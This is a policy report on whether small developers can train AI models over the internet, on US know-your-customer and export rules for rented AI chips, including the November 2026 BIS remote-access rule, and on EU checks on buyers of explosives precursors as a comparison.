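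0G Labs (2026), a blockchain company, disputes Covenant-72B's record, saying that it trained a 107-billion-parameter model with China Mobile in July 2025 over 1-gigabit connections. The claim comes from a press release, and a model's parameter count doesn't show how much training it received. The company has begun retraining the model in public and promises to release its weights and test results, which would let others check the claim.

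### The sceptics' case

The oldest objection to training a model over the internet is limited bandwidth. Pluralis, a start-up that organises such training runs, grants in its post *Decentralized Training Looms* that internet links are 100 to 1,000 times slower than those in a data centre, but argues that no core technical obstacle remains. Pluralis has an obvious interest in that conclusion. Covenant-72B supports it for about 20 well-equipped servers, but it is an extrapolation for anything larger.

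Card memory is a harder problem for owners of gaming cards. DiLoCo requires every site to hold a full copy of the model, its gradients and its optimiser state. At 12 bytes per parameter, these take up 864 GB for Covenant-72B, the combined memory of 36 RTX 4090s.

Pluralis splits the model itself across machines. Each machine holds a few layers, runs the text through them and passes the result to the machine holding the next ones. Doubling a model's width doubles the data that machines pass on but quadruples the work each one does, so communication matters less as models grow. Pluralis also compresses the data up to 100-fold. In its system, Agora, several machines hold the same layers, so training continues if one leaves. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* lists the participants as home gaming cards, rented cloud machines and small operators from GPU marketplaces, which are roughly the sources of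 computing power that small developers rely on.

Volunteers have supplied little of the computing power, though. In May 2026, while Pluralis was training a model with 8 billion parameters, its dashboard showed that the company operated 92% of the hardware. The whole network had a peak speed equal to about 29 H100s, so the contributors' 8% was equal to about 2.3 H100s, or seven RTX 4090s.

The chips ran at 20.5% of their peak speed. The dashboard has two slightly inconsistent comparisons with central training, which show the network as either half or nearly two thirds as efficient. In September 2026 Pluralis tested an upgraded system on a model with 13 billion parameters, but the run covered only 62.4 billion tokens and used about a hundredth of Covenant-72B's compute. Splitting the model solves the memory problem in principle, but nobody has yet used it to train a competitive large model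 on home cards.

Training runs with 30 to 70 contributors have coped with problems of trust and unreliable hardware, but with a good deal of central control. Covenant-72B's organisers chose the training text and wrote the software, their checking program determined whose updates counted, and participants exchanged updates through storage run by one company, Cloudflare. Epoch AI thinks trust and unreliable hardware are engineering problems that won't stop larger runs, though sceptics doubt that strangers can be organised well enough.

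Cost is the objection that has been answered least well. Lidin and colleagues give Covenant-72B's chip utilisation as 94.5%, but that measures only the share of time the chips weren't waiting for the network. Judging by the amount of text each server processed in a round, the B200s ran at about 24% of their peak speed even while computing, compared with 43% for INTELLECT-1. The organisers also deliberately kept spare participants. On average, 24.4 servers submitted updates in each round and the software used 16.9 of them, discarding about 30% of the work.

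Counting that waste, the run took about 860,000 H100-equivalent-hours. A single cluster at 46% of peak speed would have needed about 290,000. At the March 2026 contract price of $2.35 an hour, the run would cost about $2 million, compared with $700,000 on the single cluster. In Rahman's model, training over 100-megabit lines also triples the cost of a 10^25 FLOP run. People who already own idle hardware may not care, but anyone who has to pay for the chips would do better to rent them in one place.

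Gaming cards can also train small models without pooling machines over the internet. *Puro-2B* (Chen, 2026) reports pretraining 2-billion-parameter models this way on RTX 5090s. The best model cost under $6,900 in compute and came close to the performance of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a commercial model from 2024. The longest runs used up to 1.4 trillion tokens, or about 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP. One RTX 5090 would need more than a year for that, but a few dozen in one room could finish in weeks, so a small laboratory that wants its own small model doesn't need volunteers' machines.

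Reinforcement learning is the exception, as INTELLECT-2 suggests. Pluralis' *RL Post-Training on Macs* says that generating the model's answers often takes over 90% of the running time. Machines can do this independently and send back only text. Pluralis used Macs to generate the answers and a data-centre GPU for the training step. A gaming card can also generate answers for any model that fits in its memory.

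### How far it could scale

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) separates two developments that news reports often confuse. In the first, hyperscalers may link their own data centres over private fibre, mainly because it is hard to get enough electricity in one place. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* describes the same power constraint. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen such sites, which are enormous and easy to find. In the second, volunteers or small companies train models over the public internet. Only this second development would use the cards and servers available to small developers.

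Epoch AI found that the compute used in the largest internet training runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020. Compute for frontier runs has grown about fivefold a year. As of December 2025, the largest finished internet runs had used about a thousandth of Grok 4's training compute. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years.

Epoch AI thinks a frontier-scale training run over the internet is technically feasible but unlikely this decade, because the main limit is how much hardware such projects can attract. Its low estimate comes from Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulated proteins and reached 2.43 × 10^18 operations per second at its peak. A hundred days at that speed gives about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, similar to the compute used to train GPT-4. Its high estimate comes from Bitcoin, whose miners have built about $30 billion of equipment.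 The same money spent on AI chips could support a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI concludes that internet training networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold.

Pearl, which launched after that analysis, is a better comparison than Bitcoin because its miners use graphics cards. Its network had 31,000 to 46,000 H100-equivalents in May 2026. Running at the 20.5% of peak that Pluralis achieved, they would do 5 to 8 × 10^25 FLOP in a hundred days, up to a sixth of the computation used to train Grok 4. Paying Pearl's rewards for that long would cost about $160 million. These figures are optimistic because a method tried on the equivalent of 29 H100s might not work as well on a thousand times as many, and miners might leave for a better-paying coin.

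### What it means for limits on compute

Epoch AI concludes that if regulation depends on training happening in large data centres, it cannot reach models small enough to be trained over the internet.

Rahman examined how high that floor could rise if someone deliberately hid a training run. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher and colleagues wrote the draft treaty, so the paper is partly a test of the institute's own proposal. It simulates a well-funded developer who uses many sites, each below the treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents. The simulated developer could exceed every compute threshold that governments have set or researchers have proposed. The hardware would cost under $2 million for the treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP and nearly $4 billion for the 10^26 in California's law. Rahman considers these costs unattractive today, but thinks developers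 might pay them if regulation blocked the normal route.

The lower end of that range is more credible than the upper end. Rahman set the model's efficiency factors from experiments with at most 16 copies and 16 billion parameters, and extrapolated to as many as 250 times more copies. The simulation also assumes the developer has enough good text, is willing to train for up to two years, and goes unnoticed. Covenant-72B provides some support at 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, but its participants worked in public, and each of their servers, at about 18 H100-equivalents, would have exceeded the treaty's limit.

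Rahman rejects caps on internet speed, because they would burden everyone, and monitoring of internet traffic, because the content is encrypted and the volumes are ordinary. The paper recommends a register of chips with location checks, rewards for whistleblowers, inspections at short notice, and a limit on the total card memory of unregistered clusters as well as their computing speed. Each extra site needs hardware, staff and electricity, so spreading out a training run means more people could report it and investigators have more purchases to trace. Location checks would take years to have much effect, since most chips already in use can't support them.

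*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports a more fundamental objection from a critic named Mueller, that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and governing it would require total control of computers everywhere. The objection would hold for a rule meant to catch every training run, but it is less persuasive against rules aimed at large runs, because the penalty for scattering a run falls on the people who need the most chips.

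### What it adds to the supply

For a small developer, pooling machines over the internet is usually slower and more expensive than renting a cluster. RunPod's largest Instant Cluster, with 64 H100s, could repeat INTELLECT-1's training in about 24 days for $73,000 to $102,000, without needing 30 contributors. Pooling is attractive only when the hardware is free or nobody will rent the developer a cluster.

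It would also use some of the sources of supply described earlier much more than others. A used server with eight A100s can hold a full copy of a 10-billion-parameter model and needs only an internet connection to join a run like INTELLECT-1, though it is less than a third as fast as that run's servers. The same applies to the multi-GPU machines on Vast.ai. A mining rig with 8 GB cards can't hold a copy, and a home RTX 4090 can hold one only if the model has about 2 billion parameters or fewer. Owners of these rigs and home cards would have to wait for Pluralis' approach to mature, or use their machines to generate answers for someone else's reinforcement learning.

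If governments tightened checks on people who rent large clusters, the displaced demand would most likely shift to eight-GPU servers. Dealers can check the buyers of these servers far more easily than the buyers of single gaming cards.

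## US rules on checking who rents AI chips

The US government has twice tried to get companies to check who rents AI chips. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of every foreign customer, however small, but it seems never to have issued a final version. In November 2026 BIS, the department's export-control agency, issued a rule on data centres outside the United States that starts at the equivalent of 758 H100s. Sellers of Nvidia chips have since gone further than BIS requires, reportedly refusing to supply cloud firms that have any Chinese customers. Neither scheme would require an American who rents one GPU from an American host to prove their identity.

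### Why export controls missed rentals

Export controls apply to things that cross a border, such as a chip, a program or a technical drawing. A company in Shanghai that rents a server in Singapore receives none of these, only the results of its calculations. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a client briefing by the law firm WilmerHale, quotes earlier BIS advice that providing computing capacity was not subject to the regulations because the provider ships nothing to the user. Cloud companies relied on that advice for years.

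Chinese institutions used the gap. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese entities use restricted GPUs on Amazon and Microsoft cloud services* summarises a Reuters review of more than 50 public tenders from 2023 and 2024, in which at least 11 Chinese organisations sought restricted American technology through the cloud. Four named Amazon as the provider but bought through Chinese intermediaries. Shenzhen University spent about $28,000 this way on access to A100s and H100s. At Amazon's highest H100 price in mid-2026, $12.29 an hour, that would pay for one H100 for about three months. A research institute in Suzhou sought 500 servers with eight A100s each, or about 1,260 H100-equivalents.

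The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have covered both of these customers, while BIS's 2026 rule covers only customers the size of the Suzhou institute.

### The January 2024 proposal

The US push to identify cloud customers began with concern about hackers. Foreign hackers rent American servers so they can attack from an American address, delete the evidence within hours and move to another machine. In January 2021, on the last full day of his first term, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make cloud companies identify their foreign customers. President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023 added reports on large training runs, and three months later the department published a proposal that combined the two requirements.

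Every American provider would have needed a written programme for identifying customers. It would have collected each foreign customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, source of payment (such as a card number or cryptocurrency wallet) and the internet addresses from which the customer logged in. If the customer was a company, the provider would also have had to find out who owned it. The provider would have had to check these details until it reasonably believed it knew who the customer was, and decide in advance what to do if it couldn't, such as refusing the account. Each provider would have certified its programme to the department every year. A provider with a strong system for detecting abuse could have applied for an exemption.

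Foreign resellers open accounts with American providers and sell the capacity on. The proposal would have required each provider to make sure that its foreign resellers checked their own customers to the same standard, and to stop working with any that didn't. The intermediary that sold Amazon's servers to Shenzhen University would therefore have had to record the university's name and let Amazon see it.

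The second part of the proposal would have covered very few customers. A provider that knew a foreign customer was training a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks would have had to report the run to the department within 15 days. Biden's order provisionally defined such a model as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train, on a cluster in one data centre with a peak speed of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster that fast would need about 101,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. Grok 3, the first model that Epoch AI places above 10^26 FLOP, came out 13 months after the proposal.

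### How it would have applied to Vast.ai

The proposal defined a provider as any American person or company that offered "infrastructure as a service", which means processing, storage or networks on which customers can run software they choose. The definition included free trials and American companies that resold someone else's capacity. It set no minimum size, but a provider could fit its checks to its size and risks.

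Vast.ai would very probably have qualified, because it is an American company whose renters can run any program they like. It doesn't own most of the machines, but it opens the accounts, takes the payments and starts the jobs. RunPod would have qualified for the same reasons. Akash would have been a harder case, because it is unclear which American person offers the service.

Hosts would have been harder to classify. Read literally, the definition also covers an American who rents out the RTX 4090 in a bedroom PC, since that person offers computing power on which a stranger can run any software. But such a host doesn't know who the renters are, so the sensible reading would have put the duty on the marketplace. The department would probably have had to say so explicitly. Foreign hosts don't fit the definition of a reseller, because they supply hardware to Vast.ai and don't buy capacity from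 it.

The largest change for Vast.ai would have been at sign-up. It already collects most of the listed details from paying renters but doesn't routinely verify them. If a check takes ten minutes of staff time at $40 an hour, it costs $6.67, more than the $5 a new customer must deposit. Automated services that compare a passport photograph with the customer's face cost a dollar or two per check, which a marketplace could afford, though some customers would still leave when asked for a passport. The reporting duty would not have applied. Even the highest estimate of Vast.ai's total capacity, 20,000 H100-equivalents, is a fifth of the cluster size in Biden's order, and that capacity is spread over many sites.

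### Objections, and a narrower alternative

Cloud companies and their trade associations objected mainly to the cost. In practice, a provider has to ask all its customers who they are to find out which ones are foreign. Amazon can adapt its existing systems to do this, while a small hosting company might have to build new ones. Foreign customers could also avoid the checks by moving to a provider in Europe or Asia, so American companies would lose business and the misuse would continue.

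The same problem leads to the privacy objection. Providers would have held identity records for millions of people who had done nothing suspicious, and logs of when and from where they connected. Thieves would want those records, and European customers might object that giving them to a foreign government conflicts with European data-protection law. Critics also doubted that the checks would catch the hackers, who often use stolen identities and cards. That doubt is persuasive for skilled hackers, but less so for a developer who wants hundreds of GPUs for months, because it is hard to maintain a false identity through a long contract and large payments.

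Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a scheme that avoids most of these costs in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). They took the idea from banks, which have to know who their customers are and report suspicious ones. Under their scheme, providers would check only customers whose use of compute passes a threshold, which the government would adjust as the technology changes. Cloud companies already measure each customer's use for billing, so they could find the large users cheaply. Students, hobbyists and most businesses would be unaffected.

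Egan and Heim's scheme, like a spending limit on Vast.ai, would miss cheap but dangerous fine-tuning. A large user could also divide a job among several providers, each of which would see only part of it, so the government would have to compare the providers' records. For finding people who train very large models, the scheme still looks better than the department's, because it would get most of the benefit by checking only a tiny share of customers.

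The department accepted comments on its proposal until the end of April 2024 but seems not to have issued a final rule. When Trump returned to office in January 2025, he revoked Biden's order on AI, which had been the basis for the reports on training runs. The identity checks are based on an order Trump issued in 2021, so his administration could still revive them, though it has acted on rentals in a different way.

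### The remote access rule of November 2026

BIS released its interim rule on remote access on 16 November 2026 and put it into force three days later. It is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, but companies already have to comply. The Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) links the timing to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power in Southeast Asian data centres to Chinese firms and is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. WilmerHale reports that, according to BIS's announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the drafting. The firm takes this as a sign that officials disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

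The main provision, § 744.24 of the export regulations, puts the first duty on the chip seller. The seller needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre outside the United States if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies from China, Macau or 21 other countries under a US arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists Belarus, Cuba, Iran and North Korea among them. A company counts as coming from one of these countries if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered there, so a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore counts as Chinese.

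Twelve million TPP equals about 95 servers with eight H100s each, which would draw about one megawatt. In May 2025 BIS advised exporters to look more closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, so the new threshold is much lower. It is also less than half of the 26.9 million TPP that the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed each customer per year without a licence, according to the National Law Review.

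The threshold of 758 H100s is still high for a small developer, who would pay about $15.6 million a year to rent that many at the March 2026 contract price. A Chinese company renting 757 H100s would need about 101 days and $4.3 million in rent to match the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, if the chips ran at 46% of peak speed. Chinese firms can therefore still train strong models on rented chips under the BIS rules, though not at the scale of the largest American laboratories.

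### What a seller has to find out

Suppose that a data centre in Malaysia already rents 800 H100s to a Chinese company and wants to buy one more server. The seller would need a licence even for a single chip, because the threshold applies to the computing power that the data centre provides to companies from the listed countries, not to the size of the order. No licence exceptions apply, and BIS decides on each application individually.

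The seller would not normally know about the Chinese customer, but the rule does not excuse a seller for not asking. Under Note 3 to the provision, a seller that wants to show it lacked knowledge has to obtain information about how the data centre checks its own customers, including whether anyone in a listed country owns or controls them, and be able to give that information to BIS. If the data centre refuses or can't answer, BIS treats this as a warning sign and presumes that the seller knew of a prohibited use unless the seller clears up the doubt before the sale. Under BIS's older guidance, described earlier in connection with ALX Solutions, a seller who saw no warning signs could generally take a customer's word.

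The duties continue after delivery. Sellers have to tell each recipient that a later switch to a prohibited use needs permission, according to another National Law Review article (2026). If the Malaysian data centre is not serving a prohibited use when it buys the chips but takes on a large Chinese customer a year later, BIS treats the change as a new transfer, even though no chip has moved. The control then applies to whoever holds the chips, including people who had no part in the original export, according to Steptoe's *BIS Targets Data Center Remote Access and Imposes Steeper Requirements on Foundries* (2026). Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

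BIS also looks beyond the data centre's direct customers. A French start-up that rents chips in Malaysia to train a model for a Chinese company counts as providing access "for" that company, as does a start-up that only supplies it with finished models. Data centres may have to rewrite contracts to learn this about their customers' business. Companies that use the chips only to recommend products or content to shoppers and viewers are exempt, but the exemption requires a report to BIS.

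Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that BIS hasn't made clear whether a data centre must add separate customers' usage together. If it must, a hundred Chinese start-ups renting eight H100s each would exceed the threshold, although each alone would be far below it. BIS also requires existing data centres to get a licence if they provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies from listed countries, but doesn't define that term.

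A second control dates from October 2023, when BIS began requiring a licence to export advanced chips "for" a company from a listed country. Most lawyers took this to mean chips delivered to that company. BIS now says that the phrase always included chips in a third country if such a company remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS advises firms that read the control more narrowly to report themselves. As the law firms describe it, the test has no minimum size, so it could affect a small operator with one dominant Chinese customer more than a large one with many customers.

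BIS also now requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient has its headquarters in the United States. Those exempt shipments must be reported monthly. In the $300 million smuggling case described earlier, the exporter allegedly named users in Malaysia and Singapore to avoid needing a licence, which would no longer work.

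### Do gaming cards count?

The provision covers chips under control code 3A090 and servers that contain them, but not the memory chips listed under 3A090.c. The October 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), added gaming cards with a TPP of 4,800 or more to 3A090. The provision therefore covers the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 but not their slower Chinese versions.

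| Chip | TPP | Counts towards the line | Number needed to pass it |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | yes | 758 |
| RTX 5090 | 6,704 | yes | 1,790 |
| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | yes | 2,271 |
| A100 | 4,992 | yes | 2,404 |
| RTX 5090 D | about 4,750 | no | – |
| RTX 4090 D | about 4,700 | no | – |
| RTX 3090 | 2,280 | no | – |

At launch prices, 2,271 RTX 4090s would have cost $3.6 million, compared with about $23.5 million for 758 H100s at $31,000 each. A data centre filled with RTX 3090s would never reach the threshold, because BIS adds up only the scores of controlled chips. Hardly anyone would build one to serve large customers, but this shows that the threshold measures access to controlled hardware and only roughly measures computing power.

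No licence exception applies to § 744.24, so gaming cards lose their usual one here. The five-country licence requirement also covers 3A090 chips, and most exceptions are unavailable for it. On a plain reading, an exporter now also needs a licence to send RTX 4090s to a computer shop in Kuala Lumpur, unless one of the remaining exceptions applies. BIS probably did not intend to license gaming cards one shop at a time, so this may change after the comment period.

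### Is a rental marketplace a "linked data centre"?

BIS counts computing power across linked data centres as well as within one building, to stop operators from splitting a large customer among several sites. The definition Steptoe quotes requires the sites to be connected by a network that lets them share resources, balance workloads and copy data "as a unified whole". A digital link is enough, so the sites don't need a private cable.

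Vast.ai's ordinary business doesn't fit this definition well. A renter picks one machine from a list and works on it alone. The machine in Czechia doesn't take over jobs when one in Texas is busy, and neither keeps copies of the other's files. The hosts share a website and a payment system, which is much less than sharing resources as a unified whole. On that reading, each host counts separately, and no ordinary host has close to 2,271 RTX 4090s.

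The definition fits some other networks better. Salad and similar companies send each customer's requests to whichever gaming cards are free, which is a form of balancing workloads. The servers that trained Covenant-72B shared one job and each held a copy of the same model. If BIS considered such a network linked, it would have to decide who is responsible, since no single company holds the chips. The control applies to whoever possesses them, but a volunteer in such a network sees only a stream of numbers and doesn't know which company, if any, benefits. Covenant-72B used about 360 H100-equivalents at a time, which is under half the threshold even if all of them had served a Chinese company.

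Even if BIS counted all of Vast.ai as one data centre, companies from listed countries would have to use 758 H100-equivalents of controlled chips there at once to reach the threshold. That is 3.8% of the marketplace if all its 20,000 GPUs are H100s, and a larger share if fewer are. If they are all RTX 3090s, none of them count.

### Machines on American soil

The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States because BIS's licence requirement applies only to an export, a re-export from one foreign country to another, or a transfer within a foreign country. Nvidia's delivery of a chip to Texas is none of these. The National Law Review notes that BIS also refers to the "foreign data center" in Note 3 and to data centres outside the United States in its introduction, so the exclusion is deliberate.

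A Chinese company can therefore rent 800 H100s in Texas without anyone needing a licence under § 744.24, while the same contract in Malaysia would need one. This makes some sense, because American investigators can search a data centre in Texas, subpoena its records and switch off a customer, but can do none of this in Malaysia without help. However, they first have to know that the customer exists, and the 2024 proposal would have given them a way to find out. BIS's 2026 rule removes much of the reason to rent abroad but leaves rentals in the United States unchecked, so some Chinese demand may move there.

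### Sellers went further than BIS

Chip sellers reacted within days. They told neoclouds (young companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) to drop their Chinese customers if they wanted to keep buying Nvidia's chips, according to a CNBC report of 26 November cited by Singh in *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms*. The warning applies to neoclouds that rent any of their capacity to Chinese companies, whereas Nvidia had previously refused only customers that rented more than half of their GPUs to them. The headline of Leon's *Nvidia Sellers Cut Off Cloud Providers That Rent Even a Single GPU* is stronger than CNBC's reported wording, but means the same thing.

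Leon also cites a Reuters account of a Financial Times report that Dell and Supermicro told buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia that Nvidia would not let their orders ship for now. Nvidia, Dell, Supermicro and the Commerce Department did not immediately comment. Both stories rely on unnamed sources, so they are good evidence of what sellers are telling customers but not of settled company policy.

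The pause in shipments makes sense because those four countries are on the new licence list and exporters need time to apply. Refusing to supply any neocloud with Chinese customers is the sellers' choice. A seller can't see how much computing power a data centre rents to each customer, and the amount changes every week. It would have to rely on the data centre's own count, which depends on a definition of linked sites that lawyers still find unclear, and on the data centre's knowledge of what its customers do for others. It is much easier to check that a data centre has no Chinese customers than that it rents them less than 758 H100s' worth of computing power.

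The penalties also push sellers towards refusing. Civil fines can reach twice the value of the deal. A seller with a 10% margin earns $100,000 on a $1 million sale but risks a fine of up to $2 million, so the sale isn't worth making if the chance of the maximum fine is above 5%. With a 5% margin, the threshold falls to 2.5%. These margins are illustrative, and the calculation leaves out criminal charges and the risk of losing Nvidia as a supplier, which would make sellers more cautious. BIS's new reading of the 2023 control gives sellers another reason to worry, since some may already have broken it without realising.

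Sellers also lost little by refusing customers while there were other buyers, but that is less certain now. They are looking for new customers for thousands of B300s, Nvidia's newest widely sold chips, originally meant for data centres serving Chinese companies. Asian cloud firms are offering their servers to American customers instead, and Leon reports that B300 rents have fallen about 7% in a month. If chips pile up, sellers may become more willing to do the paperwork for a customer below the line.

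Ten days after BIS published the rule, companies were demanding to know who their customers' customers were, after showing little interest before. This is the most useful evidence so far on whether resellers can be made to check their customers. The rule worked because neoclouds need a steady supply of new chips and can get them only from a few sellers. A Vast.ai host who bought eight RTX 4090s two years ago needs nothing from Nvidia except free drivers, so nobody can put the same pressure on that host.

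The burden fell on customers BIS had not restricted. Some cloud firms will now turn away a Chinese start-up because of its nationality, even if it wants to rent only 16 H100s, about 2% of the permitted amount. A European or American customer who wants the same 16 chips for something dangerous faces no new questions about how they will be used.

### The Remote Access Security Act

BIS's power to do this may be open to challenge. Congress gave it authority over exports in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and WilmerHale argues that the new rule appears to extend that authority to a service that non-American companies provide outside the United States. BIS's earlier advice on computing capacity suggests that its authority doesn't reach that far. BIS also supported a bill called the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law before it could control rentals.

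BIS can reply that it has regulated what happens to American chips after export for decades. That argument is probably strong for new sales, where BIS attaches a condition to a licence, but weaker for data centres that bought their chips legally and now have 90 days to get permission to keep serving a customer.

Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the bill in 2025. He told Congress that controls on physical exports still let China reach American technology through the cloud. Under the bill, export controls would explicitly include remote access. The House has passed it, but as of late November 2026 the Senate had not voted on it. It will lapse if the Senate doesn't pass it before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Nvidia has told customers that the bill would give the government wider control over cloud services and could expose providers and their customers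 to legal action.

IAPS also objects that the bill defines cloud computing too narrowly. The definition matters for the suppliers that small developers use, many of which don't operate like Amazon. A host on Vast.ai gives a stranger nearly complete control of one machine, and the people who joined Covenant-72B never rented their servers to a customer. If the definition covers only conventional cloud services, a supplier could fall outside it by renting out bare machines, which is also the arrangement with the least oversight of what the customer runs.

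### What a small American renter has to do

The table shows how the two schemes would treat seven customers. It leaves out the sellers' voluntary bans and assumes that every cloud company follows the rules.

| Customer and machine | 2024 proposal | § 744.24 |
|---|---|---|
| American, one RTX 4090 in the US, through Vast.ai | only has to show that they aren't foreign | nothing |
| American company, 64 H100s in the US | the same | nothing |
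| Student in China, one RTX 4090 in the US, through Vast.ai | identity check | nothing |
| Chinese company, 800 H100s in the US | identity check | nothing |
| Chinese company, 64 H100s in Malaysia, local provider | nothing, unless the provider resells an American service | below the line |
| Chinese company, 800 H100s in Malaysia, local provider | the same | licence needed |
| German company, 800 H100s in Malaysia, local provider | the same | the data centre must know who owns it |

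The 2024 proposal would have changed little for small American renters beyond the sign-up form, and a foreigner with a borrowed American address and card might have passed as one. The 2026 rule changes nothing for small American renters. No official asks them for a name, and none would learn that someone had spent $55,000 on a fine-tuning run that exceeds the draft treaty's limit.

Both schemes leave out domestic renters because of the laws behind them. Trump's 2021 order relies on a statute that lets the president act against foreign threats, and BIS's authority covers exports. Neither law gives the government an obvious way to require a platform in California to check a customer in Ohio, so a rule for domestic renters would need a new statute from Congress or a state.

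## European checks on buyers of explosives ingredients

Neither American scheme covers a shop that sells a graphics card to a local customer. The EU's export list doesn't either, because companies need permission only to export the listed goods. The European Commission added some advanced computing chips to that list in September 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026).

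The EU makes ordinary sellers check the buyers of explosives precursors, which are chemicals with common uses, such as cleaning, bleaching and fertilising, that can also go into homemade bombs. The European Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025) lists attacks in Paris, Brussels, Manchester, London and Lyon between 2015 and 2019 in which terrorists used such bombs. The current rules, *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), have applied since February 2021 to everyone from chemical wholesalers to hardware shops and online sellers.

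### What the public cannot buy

The regulation has two lists of nine substances each. Private individuals may not buy, import, possess or use substances on the first list at concentrations above a set limit. Each country can license some of them up to a second, higher limit.

| Substance | Limit for the public, by weight | Limit with a licence |
|---|---|---|
| Nitric acid | 3% | 10% |
| Hydrogen peroxide | 12% | 35% |
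| Sulphuric acid | 15% | 40% |
| Nitromethane | 16% | 100% |
| Ammonium nitrate | 16% nitrogen | no licences |
| Four chlorate and perchlorate salts | 40% | no licences |

Anyone may buy the substances on the second list, which include acetone and several fertilisers, but sellers have to report suspicious purchases of them.

When someone applies for a licence, the authority considers why they need the chemical, whether a weaker product would do, how they will store it, and whether they have a criminal record. A licence lasts up to three years. At every sale, the shop checks the buyer's identity and licence and writes the amount sold on the licence, so the next shop can see how much the buyer has already bought.

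Seventeen of the 28 countries in the Commission's overview (the EU members and Norway) have a complete ban, and eight have licensing, which in Portugal covers only one substance. The entries for Austria, Germany and Spain name a law without describing which system it sets up.

### What a seller has to do

Businesses can still buy the strong versions, and they are the customers whom sellers have to screen. Suppose that a pool-maintenance company orders concentrated hydrogen peroxide. The seller must ask for:

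- proof of identity of the person who represents the company
- the company's line of business, name, address and tax or registration number
- what it will use the chemical for

The seller then judges whether the use fits the business. An order for pool-cleaning chemicals makes sense from a pool company but should prompt questions if it comes from a translation agency. A seller who has checked a customer within the past year doesn't have to repeat the check unless the new order is very different from earlier ones. The seller keeps the information for 18 months and shows it to inspectors or police on request.

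The regulation also includes a model form on which the customer promises to resell the chemical only to buyers who sign a similar declaration. A shop must be able to show that its sales staff know which products contain listed substances and what the rules are.

Sellers have to watch for suspicious purchases of anything on either list. The regulation gives five signs: a buyer who is unclear about the purpose, who seems unfamiliar with it or can't explain it plausibly, who wants unusual quantities, combinations or strengths, who won't show identification, or who insists on an unusual form of payment, such as a lot of cash. A seller may refuse the sale. Within 24 hours of concluding that a purchase or attempted purchase is suspicious, the seller must report it to a national contact point, which takes reports around the clock.

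Online marketplaces have lighter duties and don't have to check buyers' documents themselves. They must tell their sellers about the rules, take measures to "help ensure" that sellers check buyers, have procedures for detecting suspicious transactions, and report those transactions within the same 24 hours.

### How well it works

The evidence is better for the weaker 2013 version of the law. When the European Commission proposed the present rules in 2018, it reported that fewer precursors were available to consumers and that countries were receiving more reports of suspicious transactions, disappearances and thefts. But people were still making explosives from these chemicals. The rise in reports could reflect sellers being more alert, more attempts to obtain the chemicals, or both.

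There is little public evidence on the 2019 version. Each year, every country must send the Commission its numbers of suspicious transactions, thefts, licence applications and inspections, with all but the licence figures split into online and offline activity. The Commission's overview page on the regulation gives none of these numbers, and they would show how busy the system is but not how many dangerous sales it misses. Test purchases, in which an official poses as a customer, would measure that more directly, but countries don't have to carry them out or report the results.

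The regulation required the Commission to publish an evaluation by 2 February 2026. According to Europalov's *Regelverk mot hjemmelaget sprengstoff (revisjonsforslag 2024)*, a Norwegian page that tracks EU legislation, the Commission announced a revision in July 2024 to address "the shortcomings identified by the evaluation". In November 2025 it was still carrying out that evaluation. The Commission's *ProtectEU* (2026), a counter-terrorism plan published more than three weeks after the deadline, mentions a completed evaluation of the EU's fireworks law but only an ongoing review of the precursor rules. In *Annexes to COM(2025)148* (2025), the Commission promised to propose new legislation in 2026.

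Attack statistics can't show whether the regulation reduces bombings. The EU had 57 terrorist incidents in 2019, 120 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, according to the counter-terrorism plan. These totals include every kind of attack. Europol's figures for 2024, cited in *Preparing Bomb Attacks by Exploiting Professional User Status* (Hübelbauer, 2026), show that arson was the most common method and bombing the second. With so few bombings a year, other causes could easily hide a real effect of the regulation.

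The checks' weaknesses are easier to identify than their benefits. One weakness is the exemption for professionals, the subject of Hübelbauer's law-journal article. A seller usually has only the customer's documents and explanation to judge by, which was also the problem for the suppliers in the ALX case.

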